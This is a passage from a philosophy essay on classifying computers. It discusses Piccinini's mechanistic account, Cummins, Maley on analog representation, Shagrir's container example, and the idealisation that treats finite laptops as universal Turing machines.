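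The eight-bit device is programmable but not universal, because it cannot run an automaton with three states. A universal Turing machine can do whatever any Turing machine does, if we give it a coded description of that machine along with the input. But it cannot compute every function. If we number all the Turing machines, we can define a function whose value for each number n differs from whatever machine n gives for n. No Turing machine computes this function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most functions of natural numbers cannot be computed by any Turing machine.

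### Piccinini's argument against Cummins

Cummins held that to compute is to execute a program. Shagrir explains that, on Cummins's account, a physical system "satisfies" a function if each input causes the right output. A mousetrap satisfies a function from being tripped to snapping shut, but it does not compute that function. A system computes when it reaches its output through a series of steps that each satisfy a simpler function. It doesn't need a stored program, as long as each step leads to the right next one, as in a flowchart.

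Piccinini argues that this account fails however we understand "executing a program". On Cummins's reading, the gears also execute a program, so executing programs cannot explain why the eight-bit device is more powerful. Computer scientists do not normally say that simple automata execute programs. If we follow their usage, the gears do not compute, and the account is too strict.

Cummins could reply that both devices follow the steps of a program, but only the eight-bit device has a part that we can change to make it follow different steps. This would explain the difference in power without changing his view of what computes. Chalmers could say much the same, since his account already describes how the state of one component affects the others. Piccinini's argument therefore shows that "executing a program" cannot both define computing and distinguish programmable machines from other computers,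 but not that Cummins has to ignore that distinction.

Other theorists avoided this problem by counting a system as computing only if it has the powers of a laptop. *A critical survey of some competing accounts of concrete digital computation* (Fresco, 2013) describes two examples. The philosopher John Haugeland counted only programmable systems as computing, to exclude calculators and analog machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that digital computing systems are "physical symbol systems", which are universal by definition. Both views identify something important about laptops, but they exclude the simpler machines that a taxonomy should compare laptops with.

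### Sorting by vehicle and by organisation

The mechanistic account distinguishes three kinds of computing by their vehicles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system performs digital computation if it processes strings of discrete states, analog computation if it processes variables that can be continuous, and quantum computation if it processes qubits.

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, and a circuit can distinguish the two. A qubit can also be in a combination of 0 and 1, and no measurement can reliably distinguish all such combinations from one another. Quantum computers can compute only the functions that digital computers can, but they appear to solve certain problems far faster. So a taxonomy has to classify computers by how efficiently they compute as well as by which functions they can compute.

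The mechanistic account bases the other distinctions on how a machine's parts work together. Piccinini (2008), in *Computers*, gives explicit criteria for each of them. Roughly, they come to this:

| Distinction | Example | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired or programmable | The gears; the eight-bit device | Whether replaceable instructions control the parts that do the processing |
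| Special-purpose or universal | The eight-bit device; a laptop | Whether the parts can follow instructions for any computable function, if memory allows |
| Serial or parallel | A circuit that handles one pair of digits at a time; one that handles many pairs | Whether the parts perform their operations in turn or at once |

A single computer can belong to two contrasting kinds. In a blog post, *What Exactly Is a Computer?* (2007), Piccinini remarks that the same computer can be both serial and parallel, in several senses. For example, a processor may execute instructions one after another while each instruction operates on 64 digits at once. So showing that the brain is parallel does not rule out that it is also a serial computer.

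Neural networks are harder to classify. In the comments on *What Exactly Is a Computer?*, Eric Thomson suggested that training a network is like loading a program into it. Piccinini replied that the difference matters more than the similarity, because a computer can store several programs and switch between them without changing its architecture, whereas a network generally must be retrained or replaced for each new computation. This was true of most networks at the time. But a language model can now translate a sentence or add two numbers, depending on the typed instructions, while its connections stay the same. Such a network has some of the flexibility that Piccinini reserved for programmable computers.

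An account should also leave room for new kinds of computer. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines made out of whatever physics* (2023) mentions neuromorphic computing, which models chips and algorithms on brains, as well as reservoir computing and attempts to compute with many other materials. Piccinini discusses hypercomputers, hypothetical machines that would compute functions no Turing machine can. It is disputed whether physics permits them, and he argues that a definition of computing should not settle the matter. Defining computing in terms of Turing machines would automatically exclude hypercomputers, but defining it in terms of rules for processing vehicles does not.

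### Maley on analog computing

The mechanistic account identifies analog computing by continuity. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues instead that a computer is analog because it represents a number by the amount of some physical quantity, whereas a digital computer represents the number by its digits.

| Number | Voltage in an analog computer | Voltages in a digital computer |
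|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 volts | 5, 0, 0, 5 volts (binary 1001) |
| 10 | 10 volts | 5, 0, 5, 0 volts (binary 1010) |

When the number increases from 9 to 10, the analog computer's voltage increases too. In the digital computer, one voltage rises, another falls and two stay the same. Real analog computers may scale their voltages, so that 7 volts stands for 700, but a larger voltage still stands for a larger number.

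The differential analyser, a mechanical computer that Vannevar Bush developed around 1930, represented numbers by distances and rotations. In a simplified version of one of its parts, a small upright wheel rests on a flat disc that turns at a constant speed. The further the wheel is from the disc's centre, the faster it turns. Suppose the disc turns once a second and the wheel has a radius of 1 cm. If we hold the wheel 2 cm from the centre for three seconds, it turns six times. If we then move it to 5 cm for two seconds, it turns another ten times. The total, 16, is the area under a graph of the wheel's distance from the centre against time, so the wheel has computed an integral.

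This example fits both views, because distance and rotation vary continuously. Maley's best evidence against the continuity view is the step-function generator. In this component, a rotating arm touches a series of wires, each giving a fixed voltage, so the output might jump from 9.6 volts to 7.5, then to 2.1 and back up to 5.9. Engineers put such components in analog computers because a continuous approximation to a sudden jump could introduce errors that grew as the machine ran. Maley counts the component as analog because 7.5 volts represents the number 7.5 and a higher voltage represents a higher number.

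His definition includes a resolution, r. If two amounts of the physical quantity differ by at least r, the larger must represent the larger number (or, in a system that runs in reverse, the smaller). Differences below r need not represent anything. A clock whose second hand ticks can therefore be analog, even though half a second can pass without the hand moving.

Haugeland classified such discrete devices as digital, so an analog computer that contains one would be a hybrid. Maley replies that the real hybrids engineers built needed converters. A converter might take in 7 volts and put out 0, 5, 5 and 5 volts, for binary 0111. The step-function generator needs no converter because its output can go straight into the other analog parts.

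He also considers the objection that each digit in a digital computer meets his definition of analog, since 5 volts represents 1 and 0 volts represents 0. He accepts this but says the string as a whole is digital, because how much a 1 adds to the number represented depends on its place in the string.

The step-function generator is a convincing counterexample to the view that analog computers use only continuous variables, but it is weaker evidence that we need representation to classify computers. A disc integrator responds to how far the wheel is from the centre, whereas a logic gate responds only to which of two ranges a voltage falls in. A supporter of the mechanistic account could use this difference to separate analog from digital without asking what any state represents. They would have to give up continuity as the criterion, but could still hold that computing doesn't require representation.

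### Whether admitting analog computers was progress

When Piccinini excluded analog computers in 2007, he remarked that their name was partly a historical accident. People used to call them differential analysers, and he suggested that the new name caught on because the machines competed with digital computers for the same customers. He now includes analog, digital, DNA and quantum computing under "generic computation", as he explains in *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems*, a post about his 2015 book.

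The history that Maley describes supports the change. Analog computers were the dominant type for decades, and scientists and engineers used analog and digital computers for similar problems. They regarded a hybrid as one computer, not as a computer attached to something else, whereas the 2007 account implies that only the digital half computes. The 2015 theory can also describe possibilities that the earlier account left out, such as computing that is neither digital nor analog. Piccinini and Bahar argue that computing in the brain is generally of this kind.

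But the wider definition also made it harder to exclude stomachs and lawn sprinklers. A judge should record the better classification of computers as a gain under this test, and this difficulty as a loss under the test of clear cases.

### A finite machine that we call universal

A gibibyte of memory contains 8,589,934,592 bits, so it can be in 2^8,589,934,592 different states, a number about 2.6 billion digits long. Because that number is finite, a computer with one gibibyte of memory and no other storage is strictly a finite-state automaton, like the gears, and not a universal Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape.

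A Turing machine can read a string of bits of any length once and then print it, but this limit prevents the computer from doing the same. There are at least twice as many strings of 8,589,934,593 bits as there are states of the memory, so at least two of these strings must leave the memory in the same state. If we ignore the few bits stored elsewhere in the machine, the computer will then print the same thing for both strings, and at least one of the printouts will be wrong.

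We nevertheless call the computer universal because we imagine that it gets more memory whenever it needs it, while its processor and its way of following instructions stay the same. It could then run a program for any computable function. Extra memory would not help the gears, which have no part that could use it, or the eight-bit device, whose mechanism only looks up four entries. So although this idealisation is false of every actual computer, it reflects a real difference in how these machines work.

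The idealisation involves more than adding memory, because a processor finds an item in memory by its address, and fixed-length addresses eventually run out. We also have to imagine longer addresses, or someone who keeps swapping storage devices. *What is a Computer?* suggests that an iMac is arguably not a Turing machine, but that a universal Turing machine can model it.

An account of computation must allow for this idealisation. Chalmers's condition requires a physical state for every state of the abstract machine, so on his account no laptop implements a universal Turing machine. He can still say that a laptop implements a very large automaton with many components, and call the laptop universal because of what those components would do with more memory.

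Piccinini counts it as a miscomputation when a computer freezes because a program needs more memory than the computer has. This implies that the computer was supposed to finish, even though no part of it is broken. But he also holds that people can give a device the function of computing f only if a properly working device of its kind can compute f. No laptop can copy strings of every length, so he needs the idealisation to say what the laptop's function is.

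Every real computer is a finite-state automaton, but classifying computers that way would put laptops in the same class as the gears. It would also make two laptops with different amounts of memory different automata, even if they ran the same programs in the same way. Classifying laptops as universal is more informative, provided we remember that this ignores the limits on their memory.

### Why kinds of computer are a separate question

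Shagrir argues that the features that distinguish kinds of computer are not the ones that distinguish computers from everything else. He is thinking mainly of architectural features, such as whether a machine works in discrete steps. His example is a device that Itamar Pitowsky described, an insulated container with two removable barriers that divide it into three equal sections. Suppose we set the sections to 10, 20 and 60 degrees. If we remove both barriers at once, the temperature settles at 30 degrees, the average. If we remove the barrier between the first two sections and wait, they settle at 15 degrees. When we remove the other barrier, the whole container settles at

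(2 × 15 + 60) / 3 = 30 degrees

On Cummins's account, the container computes the average when we remove the barriers one at a time, because it goes through two steps, but not when we remove them together. Shagrir finds this absurd, since we can use the container to find an average either way. If Cummins required only one step, he would have to count boiling water and tornadoes as computing, because they also go through at least one. The number of steps may help us distinguish digital from analog computing, but we can't use it to tell whether something computes.

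Programmability is similar. It separates laptops from gears, but it also separates automatic looms from hand looms, and Piccinini denies that any loom computes.

The two questions can still have related answers. Maley holds that computing requires representation and that the type of representation determines the kind of computer. Shagrir also thinks that what a system represents matters to both questions. His argument therefore counts against using architecture to define computing, but not against using one concept to answer both questions.

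If he is right about architecture, this test should carry less weight than the test of clear cases. Piccinini says only that an account that helps explain the differences is preferable to one that does not. Supporters of a causal or semantic account can usually take a missing distinction from computer science without changing their view of what computes, so leaving one out is a minor fault. An account has a more serious fault if it excludes calculators because they lack the powers of a laptop, or if it leaves no difference between the two. The simple mapping account has the second problem, because it implies that the gears can run any program that a laptop can. Shagrir does not attempt a systematic taxonomy, but this counts only slightly against his account, because he designed it to separate computers from stomachs and hurricanes.
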